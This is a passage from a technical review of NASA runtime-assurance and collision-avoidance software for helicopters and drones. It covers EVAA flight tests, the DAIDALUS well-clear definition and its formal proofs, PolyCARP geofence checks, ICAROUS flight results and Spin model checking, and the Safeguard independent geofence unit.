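EVAA flew again on two Sikorsky research helicopters, an S-76B and an S-70 Black Hawk. Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS*, report 71.7 flight hours over 23 missions between March 2022 and October 2023. NASA used a version of EVAA, now called the middleware, to connect the helicopters to software it wanted to test for future air taxis.

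The middleware mostly supplied data to a collision avoidance algorithm and a route planner, and translated their commands into paths that Sikorsky's system could fly. Nelson, Ballin and colleagues explain in *Designing a Flight Test of a Flight Path Management System* that engineers installed the route planner in a slot that the software still called a "Monitor". Only one algorithm was active at a time, so the flights did not test the Moral Compass's method of choosing between monitors. Baccheschi and colleagues left the use of several monitors at once to future research.

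The middleware also flew both helicopters into staged conflicts. The two aircraft had to reach the crossing point within three seconds of the planned time, with planned separations of 0.1 or 0.2 nautical miles. Pilots could not have flown most of the runs as precisely by hand. In the final phase, the team completed 33 encounters using the collision avoidance algorithm and 34 using the route planner.

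Two tests of ground collision avoidance came closest to EVAA's original purpose. In the first, the S-76B descended towards Long Island Sound at 90 knots, on a path 7 degrees below the horizontal. In the second, it flew at a virtual wall 3,000 feet high. The monitor compared several climbs, descents and turns with a stored map and triggered an escape when only one option remained. The tests showed that the function worked on a helicopter, but two runs are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

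For most of the campaign, the safeguards protected the aircraft against faults in NASA's software. Sikorsky's MATRIX/ALIAS system, built to the highest software level, returned control to its own flight control software if a NASA command reached a design limit. NASA could therefore write the middleware to level D, a much less demanding standard, and change it quickly between flights. Each helicopter also carried a safety pilot, and the main display for monitoring separation received its data through a path that bypassed NASA's software.

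The flights exposed several problems that matter for any monitor:

- The receiver for the other helicopter's broadcast position sometimes lagged or dropped out for 10 to 45 seconds, mainly because of an interface error on NASA's side. A helicopter flying at 90 knots covers more than a nautical mile in 45 seconds. The team corrected the error and used the other aircraft's telemetry instead, though future air taxis may not have that option.
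- In the first automatic approach, the software overestimated the helicopter's height because of a mismatch in altitude references, and the aircraft did not level off at 30 feet as planned. Sikorsky's design let the pilot revert quickly to manual control. A ground collision monitor that used the same altitude would have shared the error.
- The helicopters pitched up and down by 5 or 6 degrees about every five seconds. The middleware was adjusting their speed to stay on schedule in the wind, and a helicopter changes speed by pitching. The crew disconnected the automation in the few cases that they found objectionable.

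### Can a ranking cover every case?

Like any runtime assurance system, the Moral Compass can act only on hazards that someone has specified. In 2021 EVAA had no weather monitor, so a storm would not have affected the ranking. Skoog thought his team could add a weather monitor in simulation in less than four weeks, given suitable data.

The ranking is harder to write when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a drone can avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone only by crashing into an empty field. A strict order of people before property would require the crash. A weighted rule might score an injury at 10,000 and the loss of the drone at 100. The risk of injury would then count as 10, less than the loss of the drone, so the rule would not require the crash. NASA described EVAA both as putting people first and as "weighing the odds of safety", and the two descriptions can lead to different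 decisions in such a case.

Giving control to the monitor with the highest score can also allow greater combined harm. If one monitor reports a consequence of 10 and two others report 8 each, the first gets control, even when a single maneuver would have prevented both of the lesser harms.

Skoog answered that the architecture does not dictate the weights. A regulator, or whoever has authority over the area, supplies the rules of behavior, which can change with location. For example, a drone arriving over Tulsa from open country could load the city's rules on noise and privacy. This partly answers a reader of the Aviation Week interview, who objected that moral standards differ from place to place. It establishes who writes the rules, but that authority has the same difficulty foreseeing every case.

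Skoog also proposed testing the aircraft in many hazardous situations, in simulation and in flight, until the data justified trusting it to follow the rules as well as a person would. He compared this to a parent who gives a teenager the car keys only after seeing enough good behavior. The tests can show that the software follows its rules, and they may expose bad rules in the situations that someone thought to try. A written ranking has an advantage over a learned one because reviewers can read the rules and look for bad choices before the aircraft flies.

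Many conflicts between monitors may not need a ranking, because some maneuver avoids both hazards. Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is building a similar system with the defense firm Shield AI. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes a November 2025 flight in which a Bearhawk 5 light aircraft had to avoid both terrain and traffic to its right. It avoided both by turning left and climbing, so neither monitor had to override the other.

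## Verified algorithms for avoiding traffic and staying inside boundaries

Rules for choosing between monitors, like EVAA's, help only if each monitor assesses its own hazard correctly. A team at NASA's Langley Research Center that specializes in mathematical proofs about software wrote monitoring algorithms for two common hazards. DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) is for avoiding other aircraft, and PolyCARP is for respecting geofences. The team later flew both on small drones. NASA also tested DAIDALUS with larger aircraft, and it became part of a US standard.

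DAIDALUS handles the decision-making part of detect and avoid, which means sensing other aircraft and keeping a required separation from them. Using traffic data from other equipment, it predicts conflicts, issues alerts and calculates which maneuvers would be safe. It is therefore a monitor that also proposes recovery maneuvers, but it does not fly them. In NASA's larger flight tests, a pilot flew the maneuvers.

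### When two aircraft stop being well clear

US flight rules require pilots to see other aircraft and pass "well clear" of them, but the rules don't specify a distance. Software needs a numerical definition, so NASA helped an expert panel develop a geometric one for unmanned aircraft.

The definition uses a quantity called modified tau, a time-to-approach that reaches zero when the aircraft are a set distance D apart, rather than when they collide. If s is the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v its relative horizontal velocity, then for converging aircraft

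τ_mod = (D² − |s|²) / (s · v).

For two aircraft flying straight at each other at range r and closing speed c, this becomes (r² − D²) / (rc).

Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, give the default thresholds. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when both of these conditions hold:

- Horizontally, they are within 4,000 ft of each other, or they are on course to pass within 4,000 ft and modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds.
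- Vertically, they are within 450 ft of each other.

According to NASA's manual for the software, this definition comes from section 2.2.4.3.1 of DO-365, the US detect-and-avoid standard. The FAA's draft order *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025) cites the same section of the standard's current edition for en-route flight.

Suppose an intruder at the same altitude is 3 nautical miles (18,228 ft) away, head-on, and closing at 300 knots (506 ft/s). Then

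τ_mod = (18,228² − 4,000²) / (18,228 × 506) ≈ 34.3 seconds.

This is just under the 35-second limit, so the aircraft are no longer well clear. They crossed the boundary about 0.7 seconds earlier, at 3.06 nautical miles. If the intruder were going to pass 5,000 ft to one side, they would still be well clear.

Dividing range by closing speed would have given 36 seconds, just over the limit. The difference matters more when aircraft converge slowly. An intruder 4,100 ft away and closing at 10 knots is about 240 seconds from a collision, but its modified tau is about 12 seconds.

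The thresholds are a compromise and vary with the situation. Some aircraft do not broadcast their position, so an unmanned aircraft has to find them with its own radar, which has a limited range. For this "non-cooperative" traffic, the standards committee chose 2,200 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically, according to McDonough's *DO-366 Appendix-C&D Update with Consideration for New A2 RDR Values*. If only distance is considered, the head-on intruder reaches that boundary at 0.36 nautical miles instead of 3.06. For flight near airports, NASA compared two candidate definitions in an experiment with pilots. Both used 1,500 ft and 450 ft, but only one had a time threshold, a 15-second modified tau. Version 2 of DAIDALUS can apply a different definition to each intruder, or change the definition when its own aircraft enters an airport's area.

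### Alert levels and bands of maneuvers

DAIDALUS predicts conflicts by extending both aircraft's current paths in straight lines and finding the period, if any, when they would not be well clear. It issues preventive, corrective or warning alerts, in increasing order of severity. Each level has its own alerting time and protected volume, and all the volumes use the same formula with different thresholds. Neither the volume nor the alerting time can increase with severity. DAIDALUS assigns the intruder the most severe level whose volume it would enter within that level's alerting time.

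A pilot who receives an alert also needs to know how to maneuver, so DAIDALUS divides the possible headings, speeds, climb rates and altitudes into *bands*. Each band is a range of maneuvers that would either keep the aircraft well clear or lead to a particular level of alert.

Suppose the head-on intruder is still 6 nautical miles away, with each aircraft flying at 150 knots. If one aircraft turns by an angle θ, its path relative to the other turns by half that angle, so the two will pass 6 × sin(θ/2) nautical miles apart. Assuming that maneuvers take effect at once, the unsafe bands are as follows:

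- **Heading:** any turn of less than about 13 degrees to either side, because the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other.
- **Speed:** every speed, because slowing down delays the meeting without moving it to one side.
- **Climb or descent:** any rate below about 765 ft per minute, because the aircraft must gain 450 ft of separation in the 35 seconds before it loses horizontal separation.

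At 4 nautical miles, the aircraft would need to turn at least 19 degrees or climb at nearly 2,400 ft per minute, a climb rate many light aircraft can't reach. Real turns also take time. At 1.5 degrees per second, one of the standard settings, a 13-degree turn takes more than 8 seconds, during which the aircraft get another 0.7 nautical miles closer to each other. DAIDALUS can include turn rates and accelerations in its calculation, which widens the unsafe bands. It can also recommend a single maneuver, normally the safe one closest to the current course.

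If the unsafe bands cover every available maneuver, DAIDALUS stops trying to prevent a loss of separation and looks for ways to regain it quickly while staying outside a smaller volume around the intruder. If no maneuver can do so, the software shrinks that volume step by step and tries again, down to the volume that defines a near mid-air collision. If no maneuver can avoid even that volume, it reports that no recovery exists. According to NASA's manual, the software also reports how many times it shrank the volume, so a pilot or an autopilot can know how little separation the recommended escape would leave.

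### How PolyCARP checks a boundary

A geofence monitor must determine whether the vehicle is inside a polygon and whether its path will cross an edge. Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues describe in *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems* how PolyCARP tests a position by ray casting. The algorithm draws a line from the vehicle in one direction and counts the polygon edges it crosses. The vehicle is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

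This simple rule can fail when the line passes through a corner. For example, a diamond-shaped fence might have corners 100 m north, south, east and west of its center, with a drone 20 m west of the center. A line drawn due east from the drone passes through the eastern corner, where two edges meet. A program that counts both edges gets two and wrongly places the drone outside. A common remedy is to count an edge only if one end lies north of the line and the other lies on the line or south of it. Only the northeastern edge then counts, so the program correctly places the drone inside.

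Rounding can cause the same kind of error. A computer that uses 32-bit numbers can store longitudes near Langley, at 76 degrees west, only in steps of about 0.7 m. Near the fence, one step may change the answer from inside to outside. More precise numbers narrow the strip where this can happen but do not remove it, because the answer still changes at an exact line. As the drone flies along the fence, repeated changes could cause chatter, with control switching rapidly between controllers. Designers can treat any position within a set margin of the edge as a violation, so that a rounding error causes an early alert instead of a missed one.

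Checking positions alone is not enough. A drone flying at 20 m/s could cross a 15-meter corner of a no-fly zone between two checks made a second apart, with both positions outside the zone. The monitor therefore has to check the path too. If the drone is at p with velocity v, and an edge runs from a to b, the monitor solves

p + tv = a + u(b − a)

for t and u. The path crosses the edge if u is between 0 and 1 and t is between zero and the time limit of the prediction.

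The equation has no single solution when the path is parallel to the edge, and when it is nearly parallel, small errors can greatly change the predicted crossing time. A drone flying at 10 m/s, 5 m from a fence and heading 0.1 degrees towards it, will cross in about 290 seconds. A heading error of 0.1 degrees can make the equation predict that the drone will never cross.

NASA's geofence software uses PolyCARP to report the time to a violation and a safe position to return to. Balachandran and colleagues cite work by Narkawicz and Hagen on moving polygons, which can represent storms.

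### What the theorem prover checked

The Langley team used the Prototype Verification System (PVS), an interactive theorem prover. People write exact definitions and guide each proof, and the program checks every step.

The team began with the definition of well clear itself. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, lists four properties that the team wanted:

- *Symmetry:* both aircraft reach the same answer, so neither carries more of the burden of avoiding the other.
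- *Local convexity:* if neither aircraft maneuvers, they lose separation at most once, so an alert does not disappear and come back.
- *Convergence:* any loss of separation includes the moment of closest approach, so an alert does not end too early.
- *Extensibility:* smaller thresholds produce a volume that fits inside the larger one, so alerts grow steadily more severe.

The formula is symmetric because swapping the aircraft reverses the signs of both s and v, which leaves |s| and s · v unchanged. The other properties are less obvious, and plausible definitions can lack them. NASA's proofs helped the panel reject two of the three definitions it was considering. *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft* (2016) describes a later case in which formal analysis explained unexpected behavior in the alerting logic. The US standards body adopted the resulting correction.

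The team then proved three main results about the DAIDALUS algorithms. The detection algorithm identifies a time as unsafe if and only if the projected aircraft would not be well clear at that time. A maneuver marked conflict-free leads to no conflict within the prediction period. The software issues an alert if and only if the current course lies in an unsafe band, so the alerts and the guidance are always consistent.

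These results apply to a mathematical model in PVS, which people translated by hand into the Java and C++ software that engineers run. To look for translation errors, the team runs the model and the code on the same test cases and checks that their outputs agree to a set precision. This would miss any error that none of the cases triggers. NASA calls the process MINERVA, and Balachandran and colleagues cite it for PolyCARP as well. Narkawicz and colleagues had completed the comparison for earlier versions of DAIDALUS, but not yet for the algorithms that handle sensor errors.

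Even when the model and the code agree to a set precision, they can reach different decisions close to a threshold. The PVS model uses exact numbers, while the code rounds them, so the model could calculate a modified tau of 35.0001 seconds and the code 34.9999. They would then give different results for whether the aircraft are well clear. Dutle describes two NASA tools for this problem. PRECiSA calculates how large the rounding errors can become and finds the decisions they could change. ReFlow generates C code that guards against such changes, along with proofs that a computer can check.

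A mistake in the program that calls DAIDALUS can also undo its guarantees. According to the manual, DAIDALUS functions "fail silently" when they receive invalid inputs. For example, a request for the time to a conflict with an aircraft that is not on the list returns NaN ("not a number"). In Java and C++, checking whether NaN is less than 60 seconds gives false, so a program that does not check for NaN would proceed as if no conflict were near.

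### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that intruders fly straight at constant speed. If an intruder turns, DAIDALUS corrects its prediction at the next update, but a maneuver it has already marked as safe may no longer be safe. *GURU* (2026) includes a simulated encounter with falling debris, whose path curves. DAIDALUS updated its guidance every second and turned the aircraft, but the debris still came within the chosen limits of 2 km horizontally and 500 m vertically. A planner that used curved forecasts to choose the turn kept the debris outside those limits. The encounter was a single constructed case, so it doesn't show how often this weakness matters.

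The basic proofs also assume accurate positions and velocities. DAIDALUS does not filter or combine sensor data. Its manual describes the standard configuration as a reference for "an ideal algorithm with perfect information". Other configurations enlarge the protected volumes to allow for errors.

Narkawicz and colleagues developed a more systematic method, in which engineers choose how many standard deviations of position error to allow for. If each aircraft's reported position has a standard deviation of 100 ft and engineers allow for two, the allowances for both aircraft total 400 ft. DAIDALUS then treats a reported separation of 4,300 ft as a possible violation, because the true separation could be 3,900 ft. The team proved that the algorithm reports every actual violation as long as the errors stay within the chosen bounds and the aircraft fly straight. Larger bounds protect against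 larger errors but cause more unnecessary alerts.

An alternative version of the algorithm alerts when the probability of a violation may exceed a set threshold. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which implies that the chance of a sensor error larger than √(1/p − 1) standard deviations is at most 2p, whatever the distribution of the errors. For p = 0.05, that is about 4.4 standard deviations. If the errors were known to be normally distributed, 1.6 would be enough. The algorithm alerts earlier because it doesn't make that assumption.

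Such allowances do not cover large position errors. Aircraft broadcast their positions in a compressed format that divides the Earth into zones and encodes only the location within a zone. Dutle's team analyzed this format in PVS and found that a receiver could follow the published requirements and still choose the wrong zone, placing the aircraft hundreds of miles from its true position. Given that position, DAIDALUS would fail to detect a nearby aircraft even while working as proved. The team corrected the requirements.

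Finally, the aircraft has to start the maneuver in time. For most classes of radar, the FAA's draft radar order allows 25 seconds between the last available measurement and the start of the maneuver. Aircraft closing at 300 knots come 2.1 nautical miles closer in that time. The radio link to the pilot can also drop out. In *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022) simulated encounters using DAIDALUS and models of pilots, sensors and the link, and concluded that the standard's 3-second limit on interruptions was acceptable. Such simulations address delays that the proofs leave out, but the results depend on how well the models match real pilots and sensors.

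### Encounters with crewed aircraft

NASA flight-tested the logic before the first edition of the standard appeared. In Flight Test Series 4, from April 26 to June 30, 2016, its remotely piloted aircraft Ikhana made 19 flights from Armstrong. Rees (2016), in *NASA Concludes UAS NAS Integration Flight Tests*, reports more than 260 scripted encounters with crewed aircraft, including King Airs, a T-34C and a Gulfstream III. The pilot on the ground received the alerts and guidance and maneuvered Ikhana. In some encounters, Ikhana instead climbed or descended automatically on instructions from TCAS, the collision avoidance system used on airliners.

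According to Rees, the algorithms generated the alerts that the pilot needed to remain well clear. Rees gives no rate of late or unnecessary alerts, and the total combines DAIDALUS, a second NASA algorithm and others from industry, without separate counts. Even 260 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1 percent. The flights did put the system under realistic time pressure. Some intruders did not share their positions, and Sam Kim, a NASA test engineer, explained that the radar's shorter range left the pilot less time to react.

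In Flight Test 6, NASA switched to a slower, more agile unmanned aircraft, which flew at about 60 knots and aimed to turn at 7 degrees per second. The plan in the NASA (2020) briefing varied the angle of approach from head-on to 180 degrees, the vertical offset from 200 to 1,000 ft, and the intruder's ground speed from 60 to 170 knots. Some intruders turned, climbed or descended, whereas the proofs assume straight-line flight. A NASA test pilot followed the guidance. To test the rules for non-cooperative traffic, engineers labeled intruders as non-cooperative by hand and did not simulate the noise of a real sensor. These encounters therefore tested the alerts and guidance, but not whether a radar would have detected the intruder in time.

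### DAIDALUS in the standards

RTCA, the US body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, published DO-365 in May 2017. According to NASA's project page, DAIDALUS is in Appendix G of the standard. NASA describes it as the reference implementation, an example of software that meets the functional requirements. Dutle reports that other organizations use DAIDALUS as a benchmark and that the US Navy's Guardian system includes it.

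RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) records some committee members' concerns about the first edition. They worried that the equipment might not have an explicit collision avoidance function, that the definition of well clear might be hard to use, and that no formal safety analysis had guided the work. The FAA set up a panel to determine when the equipment would be sufficient. The proofs in PVS could not settle this because they show that the software applies the thresholds correctly, not whether 4,000 ft and 35 seconds make flying safe enough.

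The current edition is DO-365C, with a change published in March 2025. The FAA's March status report (2026) shows that the agency signed TSO-C211a, an order based on that edition, on February 24, 2026. The order sets the minimum performance detect-and-avoid equipment must meet for FAA approval. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) projected that the next edition, DO-365D, would appear in December 2026 and add a class of equipment for ACAS Xr, a collision avoidance system intended for air taxis. In June, the FAA (2026) still listed DO-365D as in progress, with an updated order to follow. In Europe, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-329* (2026) invited comments in July on a draft standard for larger remotely piloted aircraft that fly under instrument rules.

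DO-365C does not cover small drones flying below 400 ft. When NASA put DAIDALUS on such drones, its engineers had to choose much smaller separation thresholds themselves.

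## ICAROUS: verified algorithms assembled on a small drone, 2016 onward

In 2016 the Langley team introduced ICAROUS, the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems. DAIDALUS can list the headings that would keep a drone clear of traffic, and PolyCARP can report a fence ahead, but neither steers the drone. ICAROUS chooses a maneuver, commands the autopilot to fly it, and then returns the drone to its mission.

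The autopilot, following its waypoints, is the primary controller, and ICAROUS provides the monitors and the backup. ICAROUS runs on a separate companion computer because off-the-shelf autopilots for small drones have little computing power to spare, according to NASA's *A Brief Introduction*. But ICAROUS relies on the autopilot to carry out its avoidance maneuvers, so an autopilot fault can disable both the primary controller and the backup.

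### Messages, planners and a decision maker

Balachandran and colleagues describe a second generation of ICAROUS that divides the work among separate applications. These exchange messages through NASA's core Flight System (cFS), software that originated in spacecraft programs. When one application publishes an intruder's position, for example, every application subscribed to those messages receives it. Engineers can add a monitor or change a sensor without rewriting the rest.

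The applications do four jobs:

- **Conflict monitors** check for traffic, geofences and departures from the flight plan. They describe each conflict by its severity, the time left and the point of no return.
- **Conflict resolvers** work out new routes.
- **Mission applications** do the drone's actual job, such as inspecting a structure.
- **The decision maker** determines which function commands the autopilot. It ignores the mission applications until all conflicts are over.

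A monitor can also propose a simple maneuver, such as a turn, but that maneuver addresses only the conflict the monitor detected. The resolvers' path planners can account for several hazards. One searches a grid for a short route, another grows random branches until one reaches the goal, and a third fits a smooth curve around the obstacles.

The decision maker consists of state machines for each phase of flight, from takeoff to landing. A state machine is a set of states with conditions for moving between them. The team first wrote the state machines in PLEXIL, a NASA language for executable plans. PLEXIL has an exact mathematical definition that determines what a plan will do, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is a good one.

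### From a detected intruder to the resumed route

Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues (2019), in *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations*, describe head-on encounters between an octocopter flying at 10 m/s and a fixed-wing drone, the Tempest, flying at 20 m/s. With a required separation of 1,000 ft (305 m) and an alerting time of 20 seconds, an encounter runs as follows:

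1. The Tempest broadcasts its position and velocity about once a second. A receiver on the octocopter passes them to the autopilot, which relays them to ICAROUS.
2. When the aircraft are roughly 900 m apart, DAIDALUS predicts a loss of separation within 20 seconds and calculates which headings would cause one.
3. ICAROUS takes control from the mission, selects a safe heading and sends it to the autopilot.
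4. The autopilot turns the octocopter. ICAROUS keeps updating the heading as new broadcasts arrive.
5. ICAROUS checks whether turning back towards the route would cause another conflict. It holds the avoidance heading until the turn is safe.
6. The octocopter flies to the next waypoint and continues its mission.

Step 5 prevents the octocopter from switching repeatedly between the mission and the avoidance maneuver. Once the octocopter has turned away, its current heading is safe, but the heading back to the route may still lead towards the intruder.

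Flying to the next waypoint also skips part of the route. ICAROUS can instead return the drone to the point where it left its path. This would be better for some missions, such as inspecting a power line, where the drone would otherwise miss a stretch of the line.

### Flights over streets, with radios made for cars

In *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, Moore, Balachandran and colleagues report 123 research flights at Langley between June 2017 and March 2018, some of which used ICAROUS. On one flight, an octocopter followed a street at 40 m altitude and 8 m/s, and ICAROUS steered it around two no-fly zones in each direction. A safety pilot followed in a chase vehicle when buildings and trees would have blocked the view. The pilot could cut off commands from ICAROUS and the ground station with a radio-controlled switch.

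The team detected other drones with short-range radios developed to warn drivers about nearby cars. Their range of about half a kilometer keeps them from crowding the frequencies that aircraft use. In a March 2018 encounter, the octocopter flew at 3 m/s and a hexacopter crossed its path at 6 m/s. The team kept the two aircraft 20 m apart in altitude for safety. ICAROUS planned its maneuver in the horizontal plane only, with a required separation of 12 m and a 10-second look-ahead.

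ICAROUS called for a 90-degree turn, then a full reversal, then a return to the original heading. A replay of the recorded data shows that the octocopter violated its separation limit at one point and was later clear of the hexacopter. Moore and colleagues inspected the data visually and judged that the onboard systems had performed as expected. The test was mild, however, because the encounter was slow and the separation limit was 12 m.

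### The Sense and Avoid Characterization test

Consiglio and colleagues report a more demanding test. The team flew the octocopter near Smithfield, Virginia, first against the Tempest and then against a Cirrus SR-22, a piloted light aircraft flying at about 100 knots. The intruders approached head-on or at 90 degrees and did not react to the octocopter. ICAROUS could turn the octocopter to avoid them, but could not make it climb, descend or change speed. It received the intruders' positions through ADS-B, a system aircraft use to broadcast where they are.

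| Intruder | Closing speed, head-on | Runs | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempest drone | 30 m/s | 16 | 0 |
| Cirrus SR-22 | about 60 m/s | 26 | 16 |

The Tempest results are encouraging, but 16 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 17 percent. The octocopter came closer to the Cirrus than the required 1,000 or 2,000 ft, by between 14 and 1,000 ft.

Consiglio and colleagues attribute 15 of the 16 losses to the test site and the chosen settings. Observers had to keep the octocopter in sight, so some encounters began close to the separation boundary or already inside it. The octocopter was also slow, needing about 30 seconds to move 1,000 ft sideways at 10 m/s. The losses show that settings that work against another drone can fail against a light aircraft, but given these test conditions, they do not give a failure rate for normal operations.

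The team also varied how it divided 20 seconds between two settings. One was the alerting time, which is how long before a predicted loss of separation ICAROUS acts. The other was the time threshold in the definition of well clear, based on modified tau. The two are not interchangeable. For a direct head-on approach at 60 m/s with a 2,000 ft (610 m) separation, 20 seconds of alerting time makes ICAROUS act at

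610 + 20 × 60 = 1,810 m.

If the 20 seconds go into modified tau instead, ICAROUS acts when

(r² − 610²) / (60r) = 20, or r ≈ 1,460 m.

That is almost six seconds later. In the flights, too, alerting time seemed to matter more. All five runs against the Cirrus with 2,000 ft of separation and 20 seconds of alerting time succeeded, so the 16 losses came from the other 21 runs.

The remaining loss occurred because the octocopter unexpectedly slowed from 10 m/s to 0.53 m/s, possibly due to a problem with the autopilot. At that speed it would move only 11 m in 21 seconds, so no turn could take it out of the Cirrus's way. DAIDALUS found changes of speed and altitude that would have worked, but the decision maker could not yet use them. By the time a turn became possible, the Cirrus was 16 seconds from its closest approach, and it passed 759 ft away.

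The ADS-B receiver decoded more than 90 percent of the Tempest's messages at full power. But strong vibration coincided with gaps of up to 10 seconds. In 10 seconds, an aircraft closing at 60 m/s covers 600 m, almost the whole 2,000 ft (610 m) separation. The team also cut the Tempest's transmitter power from 40 watts to 0.4, because large numbers of drones broadcasting at full power could overload the frequency. The octocopter still received 83 percent of the messages within 1,200 m, enough for ICAROUS to avoid the Tempest. However, earlier research had suggested that drones might have to transmit at 0.1 watts or less.

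### Correct algorithms, missing data

NASA's stated aim for ICAROUS is to enable missions in which "relevant safety properties are never violated". The proofs behind DAIDALUS cannot guarantee this for the whole drone because they do not cover the sensors, radio links, message passing, decision maker or autopilot.

A later set of flights exposed this weakness. Mcswain (2023), in *High Density Vertiplex Flight Test Report*, describes tests at Langley from February to April 2022 that used small multirotor drones as stand-ins for air taxis. One drone simulated an emergency and headed for a landing site while another, running ICAROUS, approached to land nearby. ICAROUS was set to keep them at least 500 ft apart horizontally or 100 ft vertically. Six encounters produced complete data:

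| Date in 2022 | Horizontal distance when avoidance began | Closest horizontal distance |
|---|---|---|
| April 5 | 620 ft | 407 ft |
| April 12 | 690 ft | 447 ft |
| April 21, run 2 | 760 ft | 519 ft |
| April 21, run 4 | 620 ft | 487 ft |
| April 26, run 3 | 770 ft | 488 ft |
| April 26, run 4 | 940 ft | 471 ft |

Five of the six fell short of 500 ft. Two of them did so by only 12 or 13 ft, which is within ordinary GPS error, and the distances come from different GPS receivers than the one ICAROUS used. Measurement error is less likely to explain the larger shortfalls.

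Mcswain found that the team had implemented part of ICAROUS incorrectly, which interrupted the flow of traffic data. On April 5, the drone turned away from the intruder, back towards its landing approach, and then away again. According to Mcswain, ICAROUS treated the way as clear and resumed the mission whenever the reports stopped. The drone also missed a later avoidance turn. DAIDALUS could work exactly as proved and still allow this, because without the reports it had no intruder to avoid. One remedy would be to keep projecting the last known track for several seconds after the reports stop.

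Mcswain also recommended a larger margin to allow for the space a drone needs to turn. The report still concludes that ICAROUS "functioned adequately and predictably". It notes that the encounters were harder than those ICAROUS was designed for, because the intruder kept changing course and stayed nearby.

ICAROUS also handled an unplanned encounter. In the fourth run on April 21, the intruder's autopilot did not receive the command to land. Its failsafe sent the intruder back to its launch point, towards the approaching drone running ICAROUS, which made a second, larger turn to avoid it.

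The two geofence runs were less predictable. In the first, the drone turned right when the crew expected it to turn left, so they stopped the test. The route came close to two edges of the fence, and ICAROUS could react to either. Simulations had not revealed the problem because their navigation data were smoother and their model of the drone's motion was less detailed. The crew let the second run continue, and the drone followed the fence to its next waypoint.

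### Checking the decision logic with Spin

By 2024, the decision maker used an *event manager*, which checks a list of conditions called triggers. Each trigger is tied to a handler, a piece of code for a task such as takeoff or landing. If several triggers are true, the handler with the highest priority runs. But the handler that should begin the flight plan after takeoff was not starting, and developers had added code to run it manually.

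Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, looked for the cause with Spin, a model checker. An ordinary test follows one sequence of events. Spin explores every sequence that a simplified model of the software allows and, if one breaks a requirement, displays it. For example, the requirement that ICAROUS send the flight plan exactly once is

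◇(n = 1) ∧ □(n ≤ 1),

where n counts the times it has sent the plan, ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "always".

They found three errors, each of which came to light after they had fixed the one before:

1. The flight-plan handler waited for the mission's status to change to "flight", but no code made that change. After takeoff, the model ran forever without starting the plan. Humphrey and Muñoz made the takeoff handler change the status when it finished.
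2. The flight-plan handler now started, but its trigger stayed true, so it sent the plan again and again. They moved the command to a step that runs only once.
3. When landing took priority, the event manager marked the flight-plan handler as finished without running its shutdown step. They made it run that step first.

None of these errors was in DAIDALUS or PolyCARP, and no proof about those algorithms could have revealed them.

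Humphrey and Muñoz then put the changes into an experimental version of ICAROUS, which passed 43 of the team's 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the traffic monitor, which their model left out. The model also left out the path planner and fixed the flight plan at six waypoints. Even so, Spin could not finish checking that the drone reached all six in order, because the number of possibilities grew too large.

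The model represents ICAROUS as it runs in a simulator, where one program calls each part in turn. On a drone, the applications run at the same time under cFS, so their messages can arrive in different orders, some of which occasionally make the integration tests fail. Humphrey and Muñoz chose Spin because it suits problems of this kind, but they left modeling the cFS version for later work.

As of 2024, ICAROUS was still a prototype. NASA was using it in simulations for its Air Mobility Pathfinders project, which is designing a reference architecture for urban air taxis. *High Density Vertiplex* (Schaefer, Petty and colleagues, 2024) describes the Vertiplex project in the past tense, which suggests it had ended by then. NASA has released the ICAROUS code under its open-source agreement and describes the software on an undated project page as "a research in progress".

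## Safeguard and other geofences independent of the autopilot

ICAROUS cannot steer or stop a drone whose autopilot has failed. In August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington, D.C., according to Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. Another unmanned aircraft flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and got as far as Bergen Peak in Colorado, according to Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues in *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*.

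Many commercial drones have a geofence, but it usually shares the autopilot's processor, operating system and sensors. If the processor freezes, the autopilot and the geofence both stop. If a GPS error places the drone 50 m from its true position, the geofence can fail to detect that the drone has left its area. Glaab, Dolph and colleagues (2018) note in *Small Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Testing of Enabling Vehicle Technologies* that such a geofence is only as reliable as the whole autopilot.

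NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard to remove this shared weakness. It is a separate unit that monitors the drone's position and can end the flight without relying on the autopilot.

### Its own power, position source and cutoff

*SAFEGUARD* (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, 2016) describes the Safeguard unit, which has its own processor, power supply, GPS receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, and needs no input from other onboard systems in flight. Before takeoff, the operator loads the boundaries and a few characteristics of the vehicle. Because buildings and jamming can disrupt GPS, the unit can also use a second kind of position source. NASA tested the unit with Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground.

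Safeguard has two output lines. The warning line normally runs to the autopilot, or to a system such as ICAROUS, which can then turn the drone around. The terminate line runs to a separate device that ends the flight. Both lines start in a "violation" state and change to "compliant" only when Safeguard has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits. A drone therefore cannot take off until Safeguard has started properly.

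The terminating device depends on the aircraft:

- **Electric multirotor:** a small explosive cutter severs the cable that powers the motors.
- **Gas-powered drone:** a valve or clamp shuts off the fuel.
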